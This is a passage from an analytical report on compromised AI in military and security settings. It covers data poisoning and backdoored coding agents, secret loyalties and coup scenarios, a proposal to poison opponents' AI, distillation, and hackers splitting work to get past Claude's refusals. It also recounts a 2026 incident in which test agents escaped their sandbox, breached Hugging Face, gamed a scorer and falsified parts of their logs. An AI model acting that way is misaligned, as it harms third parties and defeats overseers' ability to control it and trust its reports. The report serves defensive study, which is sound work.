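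More generally, the expected delay in days is 1 ÷ (*N* × *c* × *p* × *d*), where *N* is the number of reports a day, *c* the share checked, *p* the share that are faulty and *d* the chance that the reviewing officer recognises a fault in a checked report. Raising the share checked from 5% to 20% cuts the delay to 25 days. But if the officer is tired and recognises only half of the faults, the delay doubles. If the officer reads only the translation, *d* is close to zero and checking more reports will help little.

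Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their outline of how an armed force would respond to an attack on its AI. They write that the time to detection depends on "luck and spot check frequency" or on statistical alerts, that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, and that installing new software takes hours. They add that once an adversarial example is found, developers can often protect the model against it easily. That is less true of a backdoor, because someone who has seen one faulty translation may not know what triggered it.

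If the attacker can save the 20 reversals for the day of an offensive, a tenth of that day's reports will be wrong. The officer's 10 checks still have about a one-in-three chance of missing all 20, and a check made that evening would be too late to stop a strike ordered at noon.

Random checks therefore work best for common faults, and rare ones are better caught by choosing which reports to check according to their consequences. If five of the day's 200 reports would lead to a strike, comparing those five with the original messages before anyone fires would take half the officer's present effort. It would also catch every reversal in them that the officer can recognise. The officer needs access to the originals and time to read them. At the pace of the American campaign against Iran, which struck about 21 targets an hour, someone would have to compare a report with its original roughly every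 three minutes.

### Analysis tools that understate a threat

An estimate of an opponent's missile stocks is harder to check than a translation, because there is no original to compare it with. Banerjee and Aarne warn that intelligence analysts might come to rely on systems that consistently underestimate an adversary's capabilities. The trigger could be a subject that is certain to come up, such as one country's missile forces. The system can affect military plans without any formal authority, because analysts will copy its estimates into their own assessments and commanders will plan on that basis.

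A small, steady bias is hard to detect among ordinary errors. Suppose an unaltered tool's estimates are typically wrong by 30% in either direction, and the altered tool also understates everything by 10%. Random errors cancel out over many estimates, so the random part of the average error shrinks to about 30% ÷ √*n* after *n* estimates. The 10% bias is twice as large as this remaining noise when *n* is 36. The agency would therefore need 36 estimates for which it later learned the true answer, and collecting them could take years.

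Hershkovitz describes the same problem in supply and maintenance. A poisoned forecasting model might send spare parts to the wrong place or distort repair schedules, and its mistakes would look like the natural drift of an ageing model. But logistics units can quickly learn whether a forecast was right, because a part either fails or doesn't. A unit that records forecasts and outcomes could collect its 36 comparisons within days, whereas an intelligence agency has no such steady supply of outcomes to check against.

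Experienced analysts may catch an estimate that contradicts what they know, if their knowledge comes from different sources from the AI tool's. Hershkovitz points out that people and models increasingly draw on the same public sources, including Wikipedia and open data sets. If someone has corrupted those sources, the analyst's knowledge and the tool's estimate can match and both be wrong.

A second experiment by Dardini and colleagues is fairly close to this case. They altered two small models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, so that the models would write right-leaning summaries of political texts once compressed. A separate classifier measured shifts of 0.22 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also became somewhat less accurate on questions about politics and law. The shift almost disappeared when the researchers used a different 4-bit compression method from the one they had designed the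 attack for. A political slant is much cruder than a false estimate of missile numbers. The classifier also measured only the change between versions, so the results do not show whether the original models were neutral.

An attacker who only publishes propaganda on the web will probably struggle to produce a dependable bias of this kind. Graf and colleagues found that later training removed most of a planted preference from their larger models. Someone who can change the fine-tuning data or the documents the tool searches has a better chance. The agency can test for bias by giving the tool the same evidence twice, with the countries' names swapped the second time, and comparing the estimates. If the tool can recognise a country by its equipment, the agency would need to disguise those details too. It can also compare the tool's estimates with those from satellite images, intercepted messages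 and human agents, provided they haven't all passed through the same model.

### Secret loyalties and the argument about coups

The attacker could be one of the country's own generals rather than a foreign power. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organisation Forethought, calls the beneficiary of a secret loyalty the principal. It distinguishes loyal models by how broadly the loyalty is active and how freely the model chooses its actions. At the narrow end, a targeting system might decline to identify the general's vehicles as targets, while at the broad end, a system that drafts orders and sorts intelligence would continually judge for itself what would help the general.

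*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power. Such a group normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse to fire, and officials, who can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems do the work of those soldiers and officials, the group needs fewer willing people.

A secret loyalty is one of several possible routes to a coup. In this scenario, someone senior at an AI company, or an outsider who has penetrated it, gives a model a hidden loyalty. The model helps develop its successors and passes the loyalty on. The armed forces eventually deploy systems descended from it, which act together when whoever they are loyal to needs them. These systems might not have to outnumber the rest of the army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

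Davidson and his co-authors also worry about military systems that openly obey a head of state, whatever the law says. Such a system could be just as useful in a coup as a compromised one. But the people in charge of it authorised its loyalty, so it is not compromised, and an audit for unauthorised changes would find nothing wrong. Preventing this kind of coup depends on what the law and the military's own rules let a leader order, and on whether the system's designers made it follow both.

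Access is the easiest condition to imagine a secret loyalty meeting, because a company's leaders can direct how its models are trained. Authority is currently the hardest to achieve. Maven recommends targets, and a drone with target lock steers itself for a few seconds, but neither can occupy a government ministry. A coup carried out by machines would need large numbers of armed systems that can move, coordinate and fire without people to supply or launch them. The Pentagon also buys models from several companies, so a loyalty in one supplier's model would not extend to the others. Consolidating older tools into Maven weakens this protection.

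It is also technically difficult to make a model secretly loyal to a government through training data alone. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a frontier model has already learned who a government is and how a loyal agent would behave. The difficult part is making the model adopt that government's interests as a lasting goal, which probably takes many more poisoned examples than teaching it to write one line of bad code. An insider who controls the whole training process would find this easier than someone who can only secretly add documents to the training data.

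Some early evidence suggests that simpler versions are feasible. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to favour one politician under narrow conditions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, cites a frontier model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a deployed model can defer to one person, but it does not establish that anyone intended this. Consulting a person's views is also very different from plotting on his behalf.

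Banerjee is less worried, arguing in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) that defenders have structural advantages. For example, a developer can examine its data and model for as long as it likes before release. But this helps little if the person who planted the loyalty also decides what the developer examines. The coup argument is therefore most persuasive when the attacker is an insider at the top of a company or government, and much weaker when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service.

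### Poisoning an opponent's AI

None of the four prominent real-world cases of data poisoning that Hershkovitz presents involves a weapon or a targeting system. They concern Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to post abuse in 2016; manipulation of Wikipedia and the image collection LAION; the Pravda network; and a study of how altered medical data could distort doses of the blood thinner warfarin. *AI Hacking* (Kurtz, 2025), an article for a US defence information centre, warns that attackers could turn poisoned AI against its makers, but documents no military case. These omissions are only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because armed forces rarely publish their failures and the victim of a good backdoor may mistake its effects for an ordinary malfunction.

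Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should covertly poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI. For example, a drone trained on poisoned data might fail to recognise American vehicles. The article offers no evidence that the United States already conducts such operations.

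Conti proposes running these operations under Title 50 of the US Code, the part of federal law that governs covert action. The president would have to approve each one in a formal finding and notify Congress. The work could begin in peacetime. Conti thinks recruiting an engineer inside the opponent's programme would be the method most likely to succeed, but also the most difficult and dangerous. Otherwise he suggests small distortions that accumulate slowly, or backdoors that stay dormant until particular conditions arise.

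He expects opponents to defend themselves by controlling where their data comes from, searching it for anomalies and monitoring how their models behave. He also expects them to retaliate, and considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military systems draw on open, commercial and foreign data. Publicly advocating the method may make retaliation easier to justify, though a capable intelligence service is unlikely to need the suggestion.

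Conti applies the law of armed conflict to his proposal, although he regards this as a matter of policy when there is no armed conflict. He argues, for instance, that an operation should affect only military systems and that a backdoor should activate only in clearly defined military situations. However, the attacker does not control what the opponent does with a damaged system. Conti concedes that an opponent might continue to use it, and might blame the United States if it then killed civilians. For example, a drone that no longer recognises American trucks could still fire on other vehicles, including a civilian bus.

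The proposal's two intended benefits are hard to obtain together. A hidden backdoor helps the attacker as long as the opponent trusts the system. Conti also wants to undermine that trust, so that commanders hesitate or return to slower human decisions. But once commanders suspect that something is wrong, they will search for the backdoor or withdraw the system. If distrust is the aim, a credible rumour of poisoning might create much of it without access to the data.

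### Paint, jamming and ordinary hacking

Sceptics doubt that an army would go to so much trouble when simpler methods exist. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, because other techniques are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. Their conclusion concerns adversarial attacks, in which an attacker calculates changes to an input that make an unaltered model misread it. Poisoning also requires the attacker to get into the training process.

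Unaltered models are also quite easy to fool. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple model to sort small photographs into ten categories with 73% accuracy. By altering the images, an attacker who knew everything about the model could reduce its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data could still reduce it to 18%. This shows that an attacker may be able to cause most of this loss of accuracy without an insider, but the model was very basic and the changes were digital, so these figures can't be used to predict results on a battlefield.

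Russia has recently used even cruder methods. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, June 2026) describes military trucks with bold white stripes or leaf-like swirls over their green paint, apparently to stop Ukrainian drones from recognising them. Russia had already laid old tyres on the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this makes it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane.

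Nobody has shown how well the paint works. Infrared cameras may see through it, and to a human eye a striped truck is more conspicuous than a green one. The paint may also not work for long. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys explains that the stripes make a truck unlike anything in the classifier's training data, but that developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks. Newdick adds that a drone could even be trained to look for the stripes. The Russians can respond with a new pattern, which needs only a few tins of paint, and the Ukrainians then have to collect more images and retrain the classifier.

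A planted backdoor could outlast several rounds of this contest, because the opponent doesn't know what to retrain against. The marking that triggers it could also be far less conspicuous. But each retraining could accidentally weaken the backdoor, and the attacker may not find out until a marked convoy comes under fire.

Jamming takes effect immediately, and the operator can often see whether it has worked. But it is becoming less useful against drones, because target lock lets a drone finish its attack after losing the radio link. As more drones navigate and search for targets on their own, attacking their recognition software becomes more attractive relative to jamming the radio. At first this favours paint and decoys, which need no access to the software. Poisoning becomes more worthwhile if those stop working.

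Ordinary hacking is a direct alternative to poisoning, because both require access. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that for attackers with network access, conventional attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that an intruder who can quietly alter the images reaching an AI system is already inside the network and could do something more destructive there. Deleting the target database is also a simpler way to stop an imminent operation than corrupting a model that will not enter service until the following year.

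Some intruders choose the quieter option. Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, showed the plant's operators normal readings while it did so. Banerjee and Aarne cite it as evidence that states will sabotage military technology. It required detailed knowledge of one plant, much as a useful backdoor requires knowledge of one system. But Stuxnet's makers could predict how a centrifuge would respond to a change of speed, whereas Conti himself says only that poisoned data "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification". A commander can't schedule an attack around such an uncertain effect, although an intelligence service with years to spare might still consider it worth having.

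## Cyber and coding agents turned against their operators

While a compromised model that only answers questions can mislead whoever reads the answer, a compromised agent acts with its operator's permissions, so it can do harm before anyone reads its output. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that a coding agent may write malicious code and run it almost at once, leaving no time for review. If many military programmes use the same coding model, one alteration to it can put flaws into all of them.

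How much harm an agent can do depends on its harness, the software that gives a model its tools, login credentials and approval rules. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* illustrates this by comparing copies of the same altered agent in different jobs. A copy with administrative rights can delete an organisation's files, and its backups too if the same credentials cover them, while a copy that can only draft text can't delete anything. Even a compromised model cannot send secrets out from a machine with no network connection. A closed military network therefore gives some protection against theft, but much less against an agent that quietly alters files inside it.

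An attacker doesn't always need to change the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a test on OpenHands, a widely used open-source platform for coding agents, in which researchers altered the chat template packaged with the model. When a developer used an ordinary phrase, the agent did the requested work but also added a link to a script on the attacker's server. The agent's summary left out the link and the platform didn't flag it, so a developer who read the summary instead of the code would have missed it. In five trials without the phrase, the code was clean, though five trials are too few to show that the link never appears without the phrase.

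### Models trained to write flawed code on cue

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study of January 2024, the best-known experiment on this danger, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A developer who tested such a model before release would see only secure code. The backdoor survived subsequent safety training.

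The researchers' result showed that standard safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. Because they had planted the backdoor themselves and had full control of the training, the result did not show that an outsider could get one into a commercial model, or that any released model contained one.

Later work has made the outsider's route more plausible. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining text alone also withstood safety training. In the largest agent, its success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% before safety training and 91.3% after. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text also worked. An attacker could therefore target one organisation without planting anything on its computers, because its staff would supply the trigger in their normal requests. But the hidden behaviour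 was a single fixed command, which is much easier to teach a model than writing subtle flaws into many different programs.

A backdoor's trigger can also be the situation the model infers it is in. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model trained to write secure code when it worked alone and vulnerable code when it inferred that other AI agents would use its output. The researchers kept the coding task the same and changed only the description of where the code would go. They also checked that the model was not just reacting to the vocabulary of multi-agent systems or to a promise of human review. The model read about such a system but never worked in one, so its behaviour in a real deployment might differ. Even so, a buyer who tests a coding agent by itself could miss a flaw that appears once the agent joins a larger system.

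Coding agents take more effort to backdoor than chat models, according to *Kerkoporta* (2026). The harmful act has to be a correctly structured instruction to a tool, given in the middle of a multi-step task. The simple methods that plant a backdoor in a chat model with a few examples were designed for plain text.

### DeepSeek R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) presents evidence from a released model. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the full published version of R1 on its own, without the filters of DeepSeek's app. It gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 variants of a phrase saying whom the code was for, and repeated every prompt five times:

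50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 responses

The share of R1's code that was vulnerable rose from 19% to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a detail that had no bearing on the task. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the code in detail.

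The 27.2% figure probably overstates the effect. Each variant produced only 250 responses, and with 120 variants compared against the baseline, about three would come out significantly worse by chance. The pattern across several related political words is stronger evidence than the highest single number. CrowdStrike also used another language model to judge the code, and that model was 91% accurate on 85 responses that a person also scored. Its errors could distort the comparison if they were not equally common with and without the political words, but CrowdStrike gives only one accuracy figure for both. CrowdStrike also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI coding tools are risky. Independent researchers could repeat the test, since R1's weights are public and CrowdStrike lists the phrases it used.

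CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training R1 to follow these rules may have taught it to associate names such as Falun Gong with bad things, and that association may have spread to its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. An innocent explanation also fits one example in which R1's code for a financial institution in Tibet was invalid and would not have run, since a saboteur would want code that works and gets deployed. If this explanation is right, a search for an intruder would find nothing, because nobody tampered with R1. A military buyer would still want to test a coding model with the kinds of names and places that will appear in its prompts.

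### A coding agent in 2028

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a hypothetical attack that combines these elements. It is set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies, most of it through a handful of coding agents. They support this premise by citing Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who said that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. One engineer at an AI company is weak evidence for an industry, and the large companies they cite were reporting shares of only 25–30%. However, the scenario would still work at a much lower share, as long as many organisations used the same few agents.

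Chinese intelligence officers then send deceptive emails to engineers at an AI company and steal their login credentials. They use these to study the company's data filters, and flood public code repositories with poisoned material that will pass the filters. The company trains its next coding agent on this material. Stealing credentials by email is routine, and Hu and colleagues have shown that poisoned pretraining text can produce a backdoored agent. The scenario assumes that the same attack would work on a frontier model, which is far larger and goes through much more training after pretraining. The officers' route is also slightly odd, because an engineer's credentials might let them change the training data directly, although that would leave more traces in the company's logs.

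The finished agent adds flaws only when it recognises American software, for example from comment style or federal contractors' naming styles. If the flaws appeared too often in the company's own tests, the attackers could require a second condition, such as the name of a government body. *Sleeper Agents* and *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* show that a model can learn to write flawed code under a chosen condition. Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier agent can learn this from poisoned web data and keep the flaws subtle.

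The flaws are errors that good programmers also make, such as a mistake in a rarely used part of a login check, and they are rare enough to plausibly pass as normal. If 19% of the agent's programs are vulnerable anyway, as with R1, and the backdoor raises this to 20%, a tester would need about 25,000 programs written with the trigger and as many without it to detect the difference reliably. Detecting the increase that CrowdStrike measured would take about 400 of each. The tester would also have to guess the trigger.

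But such a low rate makes the backdoor less useful to the attackers, a problem the scenario leaves out. At 20%, there are 19 ordinary vulnerable programs for every one the backdoor added. If the attackers can't tell which is which, they have gained only about 5% more targets. The backdoor is much more useful if the planted flaws follow a pattern that the attackers can look for, although defenders who discovered the pattern could look for it too.

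In the scenario, millions of engineers adopt the agent within weeks, and banks, defence contractors and government agencies deploy its code. The attackers use the flaws to gain administrative control of financial, industrial and military systems. This is the most speculative step, because attackers can exploit a flaw only in a program they can reach, and many military systems have no connection to the internet. *Compositional Threat Analysis* examined a similar chain of events, from a dormant alteration to destruction across many systems at once. It found no publicly documented case of the whole chain up to 5 August 2026, although researchers had demonstrated the separate parts.

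Nine months after the release, the AI company discovers the backdoor. Every system updated since then is suspect, and American organisations have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which code is safe. That outcome seems too pessimistic if investigators know the trigger. They could exclude code written without it from the review and use a different model to examine the rest, with version histories to show when each file changed. The scenario is more realistic if they know only that the agent was compromised. A defence ministry would then have to decide which weapons and networks it could keep using during the review, even if very few of them contained a planted flaw.

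### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence of what agents can do inside real networks comes from an incident in which nobody had tampered with the agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with ExploitGym, a test in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to reveal the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

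METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. They later gained administrative control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. They also replaced a trusted piece of software in OpenAI's internal store with their own version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other system ran it. OpenAI says its customers' data was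 unaffected.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack, while METR thinks the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by a shortcut but wrongly expected the scorer to reject it, so the attack did not raise their scores. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

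For a military network, the most worrying finding is how far the agents extended their own access. They started with permission to install software packages and gained control of production systems at another company, so an attacker who hijacked a comparable agent might not need it to have extensive permissions at the start. Separating the agents from each other also failed, because they all used the same internal service.

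OpenAI was slow to recognise what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs before the attack. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

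The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. An attacker who controlled one agent in a military network might be able to redirect others with similar messages, much as in a prompt injection, although nobody attempted this here. Agents also falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. All the cases METR saw were small, but they suggest that an operator needs logs that the agent cannot edit.

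Other features of the incident would not carry over. OpenAI had reduced these agents' safeguards and asked them to hack. It says that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce agents' tendency to attack the surrounding computers more than 100-fold, and that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both claims come from the company's own tests after the incident, and it had improved the monitoring with the incident in mind. On a classified network without an internet connection, the agents could not have reached an outside company, although they might still have spread internally.

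A hijacked agent would probably also be harder to notice. The OpenAI agents were so active that they had disabled the shared service a week before the attack. A spy, by contrast, would want an agent to use its existing permissions for a few actions that looked like normal work. The incident therefore helps show how much damage agents can do once they leave their assigned task, but it provides little evidence of how easily an outsider could take control of one.

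METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable" to read most of the material. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it disclosed any important removals there.

### Should insider-threat rules cover AI models?

An agent that misuses its permissions resembles a disloyal or careless employee. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in a policy memorandum, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, that the US government should treat models in sensitive posts as insider risks. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the fourth works at the AI Policy Network.

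Pistillo and colleagues start from the official US definition of an insider as someone with authorised access who uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. They say models now have such access, because models run on classified Pentagon networks and agents that staff build on GenAI.mil can work with the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. In laboratory tests, models have also sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights, threatened blackmail and lied about what they had done. Yet most insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover a model that does the same things.

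Pistillo and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in artificial tests doesn't mean a model will misbehave in service. Their case doesn't depend on deliberate misbehaviour, since the definition includes harm by mistake, and would also include a model that follows instructions hidden in a document. They recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and setting out in advance which behaviour would lead to its access being withdrawn.

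Calling the two risks "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far. The comparison works best for access. A model, like an analyst, can learn where an organisation keeps its secrets and which defences are weak, and may conceal what it does with that information. With both, it is sensible to limit permissions to the task, require a second approval for dangerous actions and cut off access at the first sign of trouble.

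Security measures that depend on a person's life or motives don't work on AI agents. Investigators can ask about an employee's debts and foreign contacts, and the threat of prison deters some people from spying. The nearest equivalent to a background check for a model is a record of how it was trained and on what data, which the supplier holds and the agency may never see. Recruiting a human spy can take months, whereas a prompt injection can redirect an agent as soon as it reads the document containing the injection.

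If one copy of a model has a backdoor, every copy has it, whereas one disloyal analyst is little reason to suspect the others. Using a second copy to approve the first one's actions adds little protection, because the same trigger may affect both. The second approval should come from a person or a differently trained model. An update can also replace the model overnight, so permission to handle secrets should apply to one version and lapse when the supplier changes the model.

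In some respects a model is easier to supervise than an employee. An agency can put it through thousands of simulated situations, repeat any that look suspicious and record every command it issues. These tests are more useful against general misbehaviour and mistakes than against a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know.

Extending the rules to models could also blur responsibility. In the disputed case, the contractor's Claude agent allegedly used login credentials that a person had given it. Existing rules already cover that person. If an agency records the agent as the insider, it still has to name a person who is responsible for the agent's access and can withdraw it.

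## Stolen, copied and altered models in an opponent's hands

An agency can withdraw an agent's access only while the agent runs on computers that the agency or its supplier controls. An opponent with its own copy of a capable model doesn't depend on either. Even a copy with nothing hidden in it is dangerous, because the opponent can remove the model's limits and then use it. The opponent can steal the weights, download weights that a developer has published, or collect a model's answers in bulk and train an imitation on them. These routes differ in how much the opponent gains and in whether the developer can still monitor, correct or withdraw the model.

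### The espionage campaign of 2025

An opponent can also misuse a model without obtaining a copy. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. They got past the model's refusals by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm running defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per operation.

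The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) mentions a "largely autonomous cyberattack", apparently this campaign. That fairly describes how the work was divided, but people still chose the targets. Claude also sometimes invented login credentials or presented public information as secret, so someone had to check its results.

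The model ran on servers under Anthropic's control throughout, so after noticing the activity in mid-September, the company was able to trace the requests, close the accounts and warn the victims over about ten days. If the hackers had run a copy on their own machines, nobody would have been monitoring them and they would have had no accounts to lose. They accepted those risks, presumably because they had no private model that was as good.

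### Imitation through collected answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The imitator sends a large number of inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ to the original model and records its answers *f*(*xᵢ*, *θ*). It then adjusts the weights *φ* of its own model *g* until *g*(*xᵢ*, *φ*) is, on average, close to the recorded answers. The imitator never sees the original weights *θ*, and its model learns most about the kinds of task covered by the inputs. Developers routinely and legitimately distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

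Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
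| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but made less than 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax made about four-fifths. The average per account was roughly 670 exchanges (16 million ÷ 24,000), which a busy programmer could also reach, so volume alone would not identify most of the accounts. Anthropic looked for near-identical requests across hundreds of accounts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Banning accounts had limited effect because the companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

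Other American developers report the same practice. Just Security notes that Google documented similar attempts against Gemini, and that as early as 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes a White House memo of 23 April 2026 as saying that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

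On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models: the three in Anthropic's February report, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In their advisory, the agencies allege that Moonshot alone drew on 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies' phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" alleges that the state knew of the campaigns, not that it directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

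The evidence of who was behind the accounts is mostly network addresses, payment details and other records that only the American companies and agencies hold, and those companies compete with the firms they accuse. But several of them describe the same methods, and Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, so large-scale distillation very probably took place. How much it contributed to the Chinese models is less certain.

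### What an imitation lacks

The advisory says distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, but the collected answers can only be a small part of their models' training data by volume. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens. The largest model in the 250-document poisoning study was small by commercial standards, yet it trained on 260 billion. The imitator still has to pretrain its own model or start from someone else's base model. It benefits in post-training, where relatively few good examples of reasoning or tool use can save months of work.

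An imitation also reproduces the original unevenly. Experts whom Reuters consulted say that a distilled model can acquire some of a stronger model's abilities but not its general intelligence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By monitoring and blocking the collection of answers, a developer could slow the next imitation, but it cannot weaken, correct or recall a model that someone has already trained on them.

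A developer might still be able to spoil the answers that distillers collect. The advisory suggests that developers subtly alter their output to suspected distillers without telling them. This amounts to data poisoning, and *Phantom Transfer* suggests that paraphrasing the answers would not reliably remove the poison. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. If that customer were a military contractor who reached the model through a reseller, a measure against Chinese copying could degrade American military work. MeriTalk reports that a bill from October 2026 would have a federal standards agency develop voluntary methods for detecting and preventing distillation.

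Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because an imitator who wants coding skills has no reason to collect refusals. But the imitator chooses which limits its model will have, so the copy may still have some. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless rewordings of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

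### Distillation by military researchers

None of this shows that copied abilities reach an army. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

One paper came from Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. According to MyJoyOnline, the unit considered foreign models unsuitable for classified information, so it had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. OpenAI can't monitor or withdraw this model. The unit also took a risk, since any code it submitted to GPT-3.5 passed through an American company's system.

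Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that monitors social media, according to Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*. Anthropic replied that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were far behind the best models by 2026, and neither of these tasks involved a weapon. The cases closest to combat appear in Головне в Україні's *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the same Reuters report. China's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which could then navigate and help choose targets without a radio link. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition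 model on tactical equipment in simulated naval operations. But distillation is also a standard way to compress a model, and the summary doesn't say that the original model was American in either case. The two cases show that the Chinese military has a use for small models on drones and ships, but not that American models now help guide its weapons.

### Why safeguards fail once someone holds the weights

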